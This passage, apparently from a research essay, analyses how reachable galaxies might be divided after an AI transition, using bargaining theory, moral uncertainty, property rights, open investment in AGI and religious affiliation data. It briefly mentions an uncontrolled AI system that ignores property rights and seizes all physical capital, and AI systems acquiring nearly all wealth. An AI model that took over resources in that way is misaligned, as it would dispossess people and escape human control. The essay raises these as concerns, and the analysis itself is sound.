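Suppose a war would destroy half of everything, the first view would win with probability 0.8, and the winner would take the rest. Then $d_1 = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and $d_2 = 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, which leaves a surplus of 0.5. With equal weights, the first view gets $0.4 + 0.25 = 65\%$ and the second gets $0.1 + 0.25 = 35\%$.

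The Kalai–Smorodinsky shares depend on which outcomes are considered when calculating each party's largest possible gain. If only outcomes that the other side would accept are considered, each party could gain at most the whole surplus, and the shares are again 65% and 35%. Treutlein's definition also includes outcomes that the other side would reject, so each party's best outcome is to get everything. The largest possible gains are then 0.6 and 0.9, and the shares are 60% and 40%.

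The choice of weights matters more when war would be more destructive:

| Fraction that war would destroy | First view's share with equal weights | First view's share with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 65% | 80% |
| Nine tenths | 53% | 80% |
| Everything | 50% | 80% |

If the two sides have equal bargaining weights, the threat of a destructive war benefits the weaker side, because the stronger side has more to lose. If each side's weight matches its chance of winning the war, its share does too, however much the war would destroy.

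Unequal weights could come from differences in patience. In a standard model that Treutlein describes, the parties take turns making offers, and a party that discounts the future more heavily has a weaker position. If the first side discounted three times as fast as the second and offers followed one another quickly, it would get only a quarter of the surplus, and its share would fall from 65% to 52.5%. People who care equally about all future times would therefore bargain well.

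Equal weights also bring back the problem of splitting. If two of three parties have identical aims, Nash bargaining devotes two thirds of a surplus to those aims, compared with half if the two had bargained as one. Treutlein thinks two thirds is right and criticizes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for giving only half. But a view's holders could then gain by sending two delegations, unless the delegations had to divide a single weight between them.

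### Credences as bargaining weights

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the weighted solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as the parties and the person's credences as the weights. If $p_i$ is her credence in theory $i$ and $u_i(a)$ is how good option $a$ is according to that theory, she should choose the option that maximises

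$$\prod_i \left(u_i(a) - d_i\right)^{p_i}$$

The difficulty is finding the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. A war between armies has a likely outcome, but there is no fact about what would happen if the theories in someone's head failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst outcome for each theory, a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding everything equals the person's credence in it, or some fixed alternative such as doing nothing. They don't find any of these uniquely compelling.

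When two linear theories compete for the same galaxies, using either the worst outcomes or the lottery as the disagreement point leads to Proportionality. With the worst outcomes, both disagreement payoffs are 0, so $x_1 = p_1$. With the lottery, $d_1 = p_1$ and $d_2 = p_2$, so there is no surplus to divide and the shares again equal the credences.

Doing nothing can lead to a completely different result. Suppose one theory values only untouched galaxies and the other values only settled ones. If nobody acts, every galaxy stays untouched, so $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0$. The first theory then gets the whole universe, even if the person has only 1% credence in it.

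Using worst outcomes causes trouble too, as an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows. A grantmaker called Abdullah is torn between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has four applications:

| Application | Value if animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
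| Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Cash is better than the rat experiments on both theories, so the experiments should make no difference. Suppose Abdullah gives the two theories equal credence. Without the experiments, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and he should fund the disease programme, for which the product of the gains is $5 \times 9 = 45$. Once someone proposes the experiments, the worst outcome for animals falls to −50. The product is now $65 \times 9 = 585$ for the disease programme and $60 \times 10 = 600$ for cash, so he should switch to cash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by ignoring options that are worse than another on one theory and no better on any.

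Bargaining also has the problem that it can give different answers depending on whether people make their decisions separately or together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to spend a budget on preventing extinction or on helping homeless people. If she decides separately, she should toss a coin for each decision. If she decides them together, she should let the two die and spend the money on preventing extinction, because each theory then gets its way on the decision it considers more important. Partly because of this problem, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Real parties can avoid much of the problem by negotiating over all the galaxies at once.

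### Why the parties might keep the agreement

The main argument for using bargaining power is that nobody would have a reason to reject the division. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a race to control the first artificial general intelligence between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, which it values at 100, so fighting is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care more about diversity and large animals than about the number of insects, so the two sides could agree to remove the animals the ecologists would miss least. Each might value that result at 60.

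Neither side would accept less than it expects from fighting. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, they would insist on at least 80. In Tomasik's model of that case, Nash bargaining gives them about 88 and the welfarists about 34, so the weaker side gains more from the agreement. He concedes that this amounts to "might makes right" and conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say, but he sees no way to avoid it.

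A party can also get a larger share by being useful to the other side. Tomasik describes a contest between someone who wants as many paperclips as possible and someone with half as much power who wants staples. They would normally split the resources two to one. But suppose staples can have paperclips inside them, and each unit of resources spent on such staples produces half as many paperclips as a unit spent on paperclips alone. Nash bargaining would then raise the staple-maker's share from a third to a half. The paperclip-maker would also benefit, getting the equivalent of three quarters of the resources instead of two thirds.

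In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argues that people have reason to accept moral constraints because rational bargainers would agree to them for mutual advantage. But he doesn't let people bargain from advantages they gained by making others worse off, so he wouldn't use the expected result of a war of conquest as the disagreement point. Excluding that result makes the agreement easier to defend, but it gives the likely winner of such a war less reason to sign.

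Even an agreement that reflects military strength may fail because the parties disagree about who is stronger. Suppose each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. If war would destroy half of everything, each expects to get 40% of the original total by fighting, and an equal split satisfies both. If war would destroy only a tenth, each expects to get 72%, and no division can give both sides that much.

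Some people may still prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share. Tomasik mentions a view on which the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. On that view, half the resources are worth only a quarter as much as all of them, so a 50% chance of everything is better than a guaranteed half. Two parties with such views could toss a coin for all the resources instead of going to war over them.

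With more than two parties, groups can also break away. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of three parties gets 3 without an agreement. Nash bargaining gives the first two about 4.3 each and the third about 5.7, although the third has little to offer. The first two have a reason to leave, because they could get 5 each by making a deal without the third.

A party that grew stronger after signing could also demand more. Tomasik doubts that people could enforce agreements over great distances, since the inhabitants of a remote galaxy could destroy any inspectors. He suggests that every galaxy could contain a mixture of the parties, so that they could check one another locally. That would make cheating harder, but people who wanted a galaxy to themselves would lose much of what they had bargained for.

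### Threat advantage

In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) uses bargaining theory to divide the evenings between two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other's playing. The trumpeter would rather they both played at once than neither, while the pianist would rather neither did. Braithwaite gives the trumpeter roughly three evenings in five, because he would suffer less if they failed to agree.

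Suppose an evening when both play is worth 0.3 of a solo evening to the trumpeter and nothing to the pianist. With equal weights, the formula for linear views gives the trumpeter $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 65\%$ of the evenings, the same share as the side with an 80% chance of winning the war. He gets the extra evenings because he minds the noise less, though he has done nothing to earn them. Similarly, people who wouldn't much mind a ruined universe would have an advantage over people who would find it horrifying.

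John Rawls objected to Braithwaite's solution in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that giving people what their threat advantage can secure isn't a principle of justice. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's later statement that a fair agreement must "eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time". Rawls proposed that people should choose principles from what he called the original position, where they would know general facts about subjects such as psychology and economics but not their own place in society (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*).

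Negotiators who also didn't know which view they held would have no threats to make. Like the people in the agreement Karnofsky imagines, they would want a guaranteed share in case their view was satiable. But if all the views were linear, they would need another reason to prefer one division to another.

If shares reflected bargaining power, those with no power would get nothing. If the second party could neither win a war nor do any damage in one, then $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0$, and the first party would take everything whatever the weights. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, points out that past victims of injustice often won better treatment through protests and strikes, but the 200 million or so chickens that people slaughter every day can't do this. People might also design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. Gauthier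 himself accepted that animals fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. Powerful people who care about animals could still bargain on their behalf, as the welfarists do in Tomasik's example, but the animals' treatment would then depend on how many such people there were.

Basing shares on power would also encourage people to acquire more of it before negotiations begin. In the war example with equal weights, each additional percentage point in a side's chance of winning increases its share by half a percent of the universe, or about 100 million galaxies. Both sides would have reason to spend heavily on weapons, and the richer side could spend more. If their efforts cancelled out, they would have wasted the money without changing their shares.

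MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether someone who expects that others will never share her values should seek power for herself. They think most people could do more good in other ways. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. If people's views are likely to converge under good conditions, helping to create those conditions could achieve far more. This argument is weaker for the leader of a major government or AI company, who starts with much more power and may be able to multiply it.

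### Making the alternative worse

A side can also increase its share by making disagreement worse for the other side. In the war example, suppose the second side credibly threatens to do something the first side considers terrible, which lowers $d_1$ from 0.4 to −0.2. With equal weights, the first side's share falls from 65% to 35%. A threat that would also hurt the side making it still increases that side's share, as long as it would hurt the other side more.

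Treutlein gives an example in which the victim of a threat would have been better off if nobody had negotiated. Two parties get 3 each if they pursue their own interests, and a deal without threats would give them 4 each. But one of them can threaten to do something that would leave it with 2 and the other with −3. Nash bargaining from that point gives the threatener 4.75 and the victim 2.5, which is half a unit less than the victim would have had without negotiation. The victim still accepts because refusing would be worse.

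The damage is much greater if anyone carries out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that on many views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, and some bad things may also take fewer resources to produce. Suppose that 99% of resources go to things worth 1 per unit, and 1% go to carrying out threats, which is worth −100 per unit. The total is $0.99 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$, so the future is worse than an empty universe. Trade that would otherwise benefit everyone can therefore do more harm than good if it also gives people a reason to make threats.

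Threats can do harm even if everyone gives in to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. They think preventing such threats would be worth a considerable sacrifice, but they aren't sure that all the parties would accept a legal system that prevented them, or that the system would last. They also say there is little public writing on the subject, because spreading knowledge of threats can make them more likely.

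One response is to ignore threats when setting the disagreement point. Treutlein finds it reasonable that rational agents would refuse to give in to coercion, and he notes that a threat works only if the threatener can commit to carrying it out. But the parties would need to agree on what would have happened without any threats. Someone who stops sharing a technology may say he is only ending a favour, while the people who depend on it call it blackmail. And a threatener who would carry out his threat may reject a division that ignores it.

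### What power leaves open

Tomasik's argument shows that a powerful group will reject a share below what it could get by fighting. This is a good reason to offer the group more if the alternative is war, but it doesn't show that the group deserves more, just as a robber's power to make someone hand over a wallet doesn't give him a right to it.

Bargaining power usually leaves several possible agreements. In the war example, both sides would rather accept any division that gives the first view between 40% and 90% than fight. If half of humanity held the first view, dividing by headcount would give it 50%, which its holders would accept rather than fight. If shares instead matched people's credence in each view, and they had 30% credence in the first, its holders would rather fight. The Nash solution selects 65%, but the parties could choose another division in the range because they thought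 it was fairer. The range is narrower when war is less destructive. If war would destroy only a tenth of everything, the first side would insist on at least 72% and the second on at least 18%, so the first view's share would have to be between 72% and 82%.

Views about fairness can also affect who has power. Soldiers and engineers may refuse to work for a side whose demands they find outrageous. In a war that would destroy half of everything, such refusals might reduce the first side's chance of winning from 80% to 60%. It could then expect only 30% of the original total from fighting, and the share based on credence would be just enough to keep the peace.

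## Should what people owned before the transition carry over?

If nobody agreed on a rule for dividing the galaxies, people might keep what they already owned and use it to pay for settling space. A view's share would then depend on how much property its adherents had when the transition began. This differs from basing shares on power, because a pensioner's savings would count in full even though she couldn't defend them and would need somebody else to enforce her claim.

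### From wages to galaxies

Most people today live on wages, and that has helped to keep inequality in check, as Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Capital means everything productive except labour, such as machines and buildings. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful to her than the first two. So as rich people accumulate capital, each unit of it earns less, and wages rise. Owners of capital in developed countries have historically received between 20% and 40% of all income.

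If machines could do every job, robots would stay useful as their number grew, even without more workers. Nearly all income would go to the robots' owners, and people who started with nothing could no longer build wealth by working.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns after full automation, the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

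Small differences in saving would widen the gap further. Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 20% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other spends a quarter of her income, their fortunes grow by 20% and 15% a year, and after a century the first is about 70 times as rich. Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up with people who started rich, saved patiently, bound their heirs to do the same and took roughly the right amount of risk. (The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, gives the right amount under simplified conditions.) In a note introducing their essay, Patel predicts that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will probably control all the galaxies.

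He and Trammell mean this as a warning. To prevent it, they propose a steeply progressive tax on capital. Governments would have to coordinate the tax worldwide, because owners could otherwise build their robot factories wherever taxes were lowest. Some might build them in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

### What the prediction depends on

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks several premises are unstated and implausible. People would have to remain the main owners of capital and invest sensibly while AI systems outthought them. Everyone would also have to respect private property on any scale, including whole galaxies. He argues that if AI systems could own property, those instructed to maximise returns would end up with nearly all of it, and that without the ability to own property, AI systems would find it hard to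 do business.

Economists have also questioned whether capital will replace labour so completely. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that most estimates find firms can't easily substitute machines for workers, though he finds it plausible that AI will change this. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* adds that some goods are "human-intrinsic", as a live concert might be if the audience wants a human performer. If robot owners spent much of their income on such goods, people without capital could still earn money and invest it.

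Voters might also tax great fortunes heavily. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers this quite likely once the alternative is to have immortal, unemployed plutocrats above them forever. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if democratic control lasts. If it doesn't, whoever has taken control will decide how much everyone else's property is worth. Either way, people would keep what they originally owned only if those in power chose to let them.

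The officials and executives in charge of the transition might well choose to let existing property rights carry over. Many of them will have property of their own to protect, and keeping the current system wouldn't require anyone to design a new one. Companies will also probably try to build AI systems that obey the law.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an AI system that nobody controls, which ignores human property rights, takes all physical capital and sets human incomes at any level it chooses, possibly zero. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal title in such a world to waving a crayon-written claim of ownership at the sea. This is a good reason not to count on owning galaxies, but it doesn't favour a different basis for dividing the future, because an AI system that ignored title deeds could just as easily ignore a division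 by headcount.

Distance would make enforcement harder even in a friendly world. If someone trespassed in a galaxy a billion light years away, a court on Earth wouldn't hear of it for at least a billion years. An owner would have to rely on machines she had sent there, or on a common authority with machines in every galaxy.

### How many galaxies is a fortune worth?

In *If the stars were given out today*, the blogger lovre calculates what each wealth group would get if officials divided the stars in proportion to present wealth. The results below use 4.4 million stars per dollar and 100 billion stars per galaxy.

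| Net worth | Share of people | Share of the universe | Galaxies per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under \$10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| \$10,000 to \$100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 0.7 |
| \$100,000 to \$1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 6 |
| Over \$1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 79 |

If galaxies were divided in proportion to wealth, about 82% of people would get less on average than the two and a half galaxies each would get from an equal division. The 2,638 people with between \$1 billion and \$50 billion would get about 190,000 galaxies each, and the 26 richer than that would get about 4.9 million each. Elon Musk, who had \$432 billion at the end of 2024, would get 19 million, or roughly a thousandth of the reachable universe.

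The arithmetic is right, apart from small rounding differences, but some inputs are rough. The averages assume 8 billion people, while the wealth percentages, from the bank UBS, describe adults. If there are about 5.5 billion adults, each millionaire would get about 115 galaxies, and children would get nothing of their own. The wealth total is for 2022, so comparing it with Musk's fortune at the end of 2024 slightly exaggerates his share. The star count is near the bottom of Ord's range, but this matters less because a higher count would give everyone more stars without changing anyone's percentage.

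Averages also hide the people with nothing. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans, who would get no stars, have no wealth or are in debt.

The result could be even more unequal if owners had to pay for galaxies out of their later wealth, because automation will raise the value of some property far more than others. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots. Company shares are a better investment, but in 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half owned 1%.

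Letting unequal wealth carry over need not be a disaster for people with satiable wants, since even the poorest group would average about 3 billion stars per person. Mowshowitz says he would be delighted to have a thousand times his present wealth and never grow old, even if other people owned galaxies. He takes more seriously the worry that the very wealthy will use their wealth to gain political power, which they could then use against everyone else.

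If only the Milky Way were available, a star would cost \$4,500 and people in the poorest group would average about a sixth of a star. Astral Codex Ten points out that there would be over 100 million stars for each of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires, who couldn't populate them alone. They might compete for settlers by offering good living conditions, or they might fill their worlds with descendants and people designed to their specifications. In the second case, the people left on Earth would be a tiny fraction of humanity within a few thousand years.

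### Does owning a factory entitle someone to a galaxy?

Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known philosophical defence of existing property. Nozick argues that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, by fairly taking what nobody owned or by receiving something from its owner through a voluntary exchange or gift. The overall distribution doesn't matter. On this view, if a woman earned her savings fairly, a government that took them to match some ideal distribution would wrong her, and the arrival of powerful AI doesn't obviously change that.

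But nobody owns the galaxies yet, so refusing her one takes nothing from her. Dividing them in proportion to wealth would itself impose a pattern, much as governments do when they allocate fishing or emissions quotas by past catches or emissions. Nozick's theory supports her claim to her savings, but not that division.

The question would instead be how people can come to own something unowned. John Locke argued in 1689 that they do so by mixing their labour with it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. He was thinking of farmers who clear and plant land. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars comes to own that plot, the planet or the entire uninhabited universe. If landing a probe were enough to claim a galaxy, the first person to launch could take nearly everything, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the launches would need only six hours of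 the Sun's output. Shares would then depend on speed, and a slightly slower rival with twice the money might get nothing.

Locke's condition, usually called the proviso, might prevent this. The supply of reachable galaxies is limited, so anyone who takes a thousand leaves fewer for others. One way to leave everybody "enough, and as good" is for nobody to take more than an equal share. Left-libertarian philosophers such as Hillel Steiner accept private property but defend equal claims to natural resources along these lines. Nozick preferred a weaker condition, under which people may not claim something if that makes others worse off by ending their free use of it, but may do so if others only lose the chance to claim it themselves. Nobody uses the distant galaxies now, so his condition would rule out very little.

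Under the first reading, each person may claim two and a half galaxies, while under the second, one person may claim all 20 billion. The first seems fairer, because it is hard to see why someone should have a right to exclude everyone else from a galaxy they haven't reached. Neither reading gives people galaxies in proportion to their wealth.

Nozick's theory doesn't fully protect present holdings either. He accepted that people may owe compensation for past injustice, and some of today's fortunes go back to conquest, slavery or theft. Nobody has the records to trace every fortune to its origin, so someone who takes the theory seriously can't assume that everyone is entitled to their current wealth.

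Governments could partly settle this question before most people have thought about it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects them to decide soon who has rights over asteroid mining, and warns that such decisions could set precedents for much larger uses of space. It mentions bans, a requirement for United Nations approval and informal norms as possible restrictions. Letting mining companies keep whatever they reach might seem harmless for asteroids, but the same rule could be terrible if it were later applied to galaxies.

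### Selling shares in AI to the world

A more practical reason to respect property is that rich and powerful people have less reason to fight a transition if they expect to keep their wealth and power. This is one of Bostrom's (2025) arguments in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. In Bostrom's model, one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to investors around the world. Foreign governments could also buy shares, with each country perhaps limited to 20% of the company.

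Buyers would need to trust that the host government wouldn't later seize the company. Bostrom suggests laws and treaties against nationalisation, and data centres in several countries. A group of foreign states could also hold cryptographic keys to the company's computers, which would keep running only while enough of those states approved. If politicians and business leaders in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. A rival state with a large stake might also be slightly less desperate to win the race.

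Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than it sounds. Global wealth has a Gini coefficient of about 0.89, and he guesses that the figure for share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's population would own everything, for a coefficient of 0.96. Open investment is therefore more equal than a plan that excludes almost everyone, but equal ownership by all of humanity would have a coefficient of 0. Bostrom replies that the people who now hold power would be unlikely to accept a more inclusive plan, and that setting one up could take too long.

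Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, not as a way to divide the universe. It could still affect the division by widening ownership beforehand. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest, so a church with many poor members could enter the transition with a stake. He notes that if one owner of 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1% of them, every living person could have about 10 solar systems. That would be plenty for most personal needs, but negligible for anyone with a linear view.

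According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, Wei Dai objects that the model rewards the founders and early investors of AI companies for increasing the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom replies that the present system doesn't tax people for adding to that risk, and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for acting on the incentives they had. He prefers moral praise and blame, along with higher taxes if they stop well short of confiscation.

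His reply is reasonable for the profits that investors were promised, but much weaker for galaxies, which nobody promised them. Society could honour every share without granting shareholders a claim to the rest of the universe. OpenAI once set a similar limit by capping its investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit.

### The rush to be rich in time

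If people's rank in wealth at the transition became permanent, every dollar they owned beforehand would matter far more than it does now. Trammell and Patel advise people who want a significant share to accumulate capital as early as possible, get into private AI companies and take unusually large risks, since they have no other hope of catching up, even though most of them will go bankrupt. They advise anyone who reaches the top to save almost everything.

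Anyone with a linear view who took this advice seriously would have to give up many stars to help people now. At lovre's rate, the \$100 that could save a year of life through malaria nets in 2016 is a claim on about 440 million stars. Someone who expects to fill those stars with happy beings would therefore have to keep the money, as would someone with a far worse plan for them.

Some of this saving would be useful, since it would pay for factories and research. But buying into AI companies is the quickest way to get ahead, and the most valuable companies may be those that develop AI fastest. Investors as a group want the transition to go safely, because a catastrophe would leave them with nothing, but each investor gains by backing whichever company seems likely to win.

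People born later would miss the investment returns available early in the transition. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which these returns are a thousandfold a year, so someone who invested half of a \$50,000 basic income would have \$25 million a year later. Everyone alive at the start could also keep investing for centuries before the first settlers of a distant galaxy were born. The richest people might then be the oldest, whatever they believed.

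### Why wealth is a poor guide to conviction

Wealth is very weak evidence of how many people hold a view or whether it is true. If galaxies were divided by wealth, a religion shared by 100 million people with \$1,000 each (\$100 billion in total) would get 4.4 million galaxies, and whatever Musk favours would get more than four times as many. Dividing by headcount would give the religion 250 million. Some people grow rich by making things that others want, which is a good reason to let them keep the money but no reason to think they know how galaxies should be used.

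The size of a view's share would also depend on how generous its adherents are. If $h_j$ is the fraction of the world's wealth that person $j$ owns and $f_{ij}$ is the fraction of it that she would devote to view $i$, then the view's share is

$$s_i = \sum_j h_j f_{ij}$$

Suppose the followers of a large religion own 30% of all wealth and would devote a twentieth of it to their faith, while the members of a small sect own 2% and would devote all of it. The religion gets 1.5% of the universe and the sect gets 2%. If nobody else gives anything to a cause, the remaining 96.5% goes to private projects. That figure is plausible, since today's billionaires give away little of what their wealth could earn.

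Saving would shift the shares further. If everyone earned 20% a year, and the adherents of a linear view started with 1% of all wealth and reinvested all their returns while everyone else spent a quarter of theirs, the adherents would own half of all wealth after about 108 years. People who merely wanted to be richer than their neighbours could save just as much, so saving wouldn't reliably favour moral aims.

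Charitable trusts are the form of property most like a share that belongs to a view. Trammell and Patel expect them to hold a growing part of the world's capital if they spend slowly. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, though one that earned 20% would still grow by about 15%. But a trust serves the purposes of whoever had money to leave, and its trustees might still be following a donor's wishes long after everyone who shared them has died.

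## How different are the shares that each basis yields?

Suppose 1,000 people hold four views, A to D, and want to divide the reachable galaxies among them. Most people hold A, but B's adherents are richer and have the stronger army. C has only 20 adherents, though many other people find it fairly plausible. D has 80 adherents, most of them wealthy. The five bases give these shares:

| Basis | A | B | C | D |
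|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherents (600, 300, 20 and 80 people) | 60% | 30% | 2% | 8% |
| Average credence | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Holdings | 20% | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Bargaining power | 27.5% | 42.5% | 13.5% | 16.5% |

The holdings row assumes that people would devote everything they own to their view, although in practice they would keep much of it for themselves. For bargaining power, the four sides have chances of 30%, 60%, 2% and 8% of winning a war that would destroy half of everything. They have equal bargaining weights, so each view gets the share it could expect from war, which is half its chance of winning, plus a quarter of the half that peace would save.

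C's adherents would do best with equal shares, which would give them 5 billion galaxies, compared with 400 million under a headcount. The difference matters mainly if their view is linear. A's adherents would choose a headcount because they are numerous and poor, and they would do worst if shares followed holdings. B's adherents would choose holdings. D's adherents would do equally well with holdings or equal shares, since both give them 25%, and worst with a headcount, since they own more than nine times as much per person as A's adherents.

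Voting on which basis to use wouldn't settle the matter fairly, because someone would first have to decide how to weight the votes. With one vote per person, A's 600 adherents would choose a headcount, while with one vote per dollar, holdings would beat every other basis head-to-head. In this example, nobody ranks average credence or bargaining power first or last.

Average credence gives A much less than a headcount does because A's adherents have doubts. Their average credence in A is at most about 58%, even assuming that nobody else gives it any credence. C gains from other people's doubts, since its 20 adherents can contribute at most 2 of its 15 percentage points and at least 13 must come from people who favour another view. The headcount here assigns each person wholly to the view she gives most credence. Dividing each person among the views in proportion to her credences would remove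 the difference.

C's share under bargaining power depends almost entirely on the assumptions about the war. Its chance of winning accounts for 1 of its 13.5 percentage points, and the rest is an equal share of what peace would save. If war would destroy only a tenth of everything, C would get 4.3%. If war would destroy everything, C would get 25%, the same as under equal shares. If the bargaining weights matched the chances of winning, C would get only 2%.

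Splitting a view would change only two rows of the table. If A's adherents formed two groups of 300, each with half of A's original chance of winning, their combined share would rise from 25% to 40% under equal shares. If the groups also negotiated separately, their combined share under bargaining power would rise from 27.5% to 35%, and C's share would fall to 11%.

### Religion as a stand-in for values

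No worldwide figures show what people want done with distant galaxies, so the table uses religious affiliation, a poor substitute but one that researchers have measured worldwide. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) draws on more than 2,700 censuses and surveys and sorts people into seven groups. In 2020, 24.2% of people had no religious affiliation, 4.1% were Buddhists and 2.2% belonged to smaller religions. The table combines these three groups as "everyone else" because the best available estimate of wealth by religion doesn't separate them.

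That estimate comes from the research firm New World Wealth, and Business Standard reported it in *Christians hold largest percentage of global wealth* (January 2015). As a check, the income column uses figures from Grim and Connor's *Changing religion, changing economies* (2015).

| Group | Adherents, 2020 | Wealth, reported 2015 | Income, 2010 | Equal shares, five groups | Equal shares, seven groups |
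|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | 55.0% | 44% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Muslims | 25.6% | 5.8% | 16% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Hindus | 14.9% | 3.3% | 6% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Jews | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Everyone else | 30.5% | 34.8% | 34% | 20% | 42.9% |

On these figures, Muslims would get about 5.1 billion galaxies if shares followed headcount, but only 1.2 billion if they followed wealth. Christians' share would rise from 5.8 billion to 11 billion with the same change.

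The wealth figures are weak evidence. They are more than a decade old, and the article doesn't explain how the firm produced them. It also misstates the number of Muslim millionaires as 8,854,100. It says that they make up 6.5% of all millionaires, but its other figures imply a total of only about 13 million. Someone probably typed an extra 8, since 854,100 would fit the percentage and make the groups add up.

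Grim and Connor explain their method, but they estimate income rather than wealth. They divide each country's gross domestic product (GDP) among its religious groups. If a group makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the population and has a relative income of $w_i$, its share is

$$\frac{p_i w_i}{\sum_j p_j w_j}$$

In the United States in 2010, for example, 78.3% of people were Christian, with a relative income of 0.74, and 16.4% were unaffiliated, with a relative income of 0.81. Including the smaller groups in the same calculation gives Christians 75.0% of the country's GDP and the unaffiliated 17.2%. The two researchers had data on income differences within countries covering about 83% of the world's population. Where they lacked reliable data, they generally assumed the groups were equally well off.

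The income figures also adjust for prices, because a dollar buys more in poorer countries. That makes sense for comparing living standards, but a galaxy wouldn't be cheaper in a poorer country, so the income column probably overstates how many galaxies people there could buy. Wealth is also usually more unequal than income, so the true figure for Muslims' holdings may well lie between 5.8% and 16%.

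These totals hide large differences within religions. In 2010, about 24% of Christians lived in sub-Saharan Africa, but Grim and Connor estimate that they had only 4% of all Christians' income. If African and American Christians wanted different things from the future, the share that Christians received by income would mostly serve the Americans.

There are no comparable figures for the other two bases. Armies belong to states rather than religions, so it is hard to say what Hindus or Buddhists could secure in a negotiation. Affiliation data don't measure credences either, because a census counts a firm believer and someone with serious doubts the same way.

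### What an affiliation leaves out

Even the headcount depends heavily on definitions. Grim and Connor, using Pew's earlier estimates, put the unaffiliated at about 16% of humanity in 2010. Pew Research Center now puts them at 23.3% for the same year, mainly because it changed how it counts people in China. Pew used to adjust for surveys that missed some religious people. It now relies on formal religious identity, so it counts many people who take part in religious practices without belonging to a religion as unaffiliated. If the universe were divided by headcount, this change would give the unaffiliated more than a billion additional galaxies.

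The total for "everyone else" (the unaffiliated, Buddhists and smaller religions) hardly changes, however. It is about 30% in the older estimates and 30.4% in the new ones. The recount mostly moved people among these three groups, so the uncertainty is largely about the boundaries between them.

The shares also depend on whether children count. Where surveys cover only adults, Pew Research Center generally assumes that children share their mother's religion. A third of Muslims are under 15, compared with roughly a quarter of all people, so leaving out children under 15 would reduce the Muslim share from 25.6% to about 23%.

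Religious affiliation is also an unreliable guide to belief. Evans, Lesage and Corichi (2025), in *Many Religious ‘Nones’ Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs*, report that 92% of unaffiliated adults in Brazil believe in God, compared with 45% in the United States and 10% in Sweden. In the United States, 29% of adults are unaffiliated, but only 8% are unaffiliated and also reject God, an afterlife and anything spiritual beyond the natural world. In Mexico the figures are 20% and 2%. A secular view's share of the future could therefore be several times as large if it were based on affiliation rather than belief.

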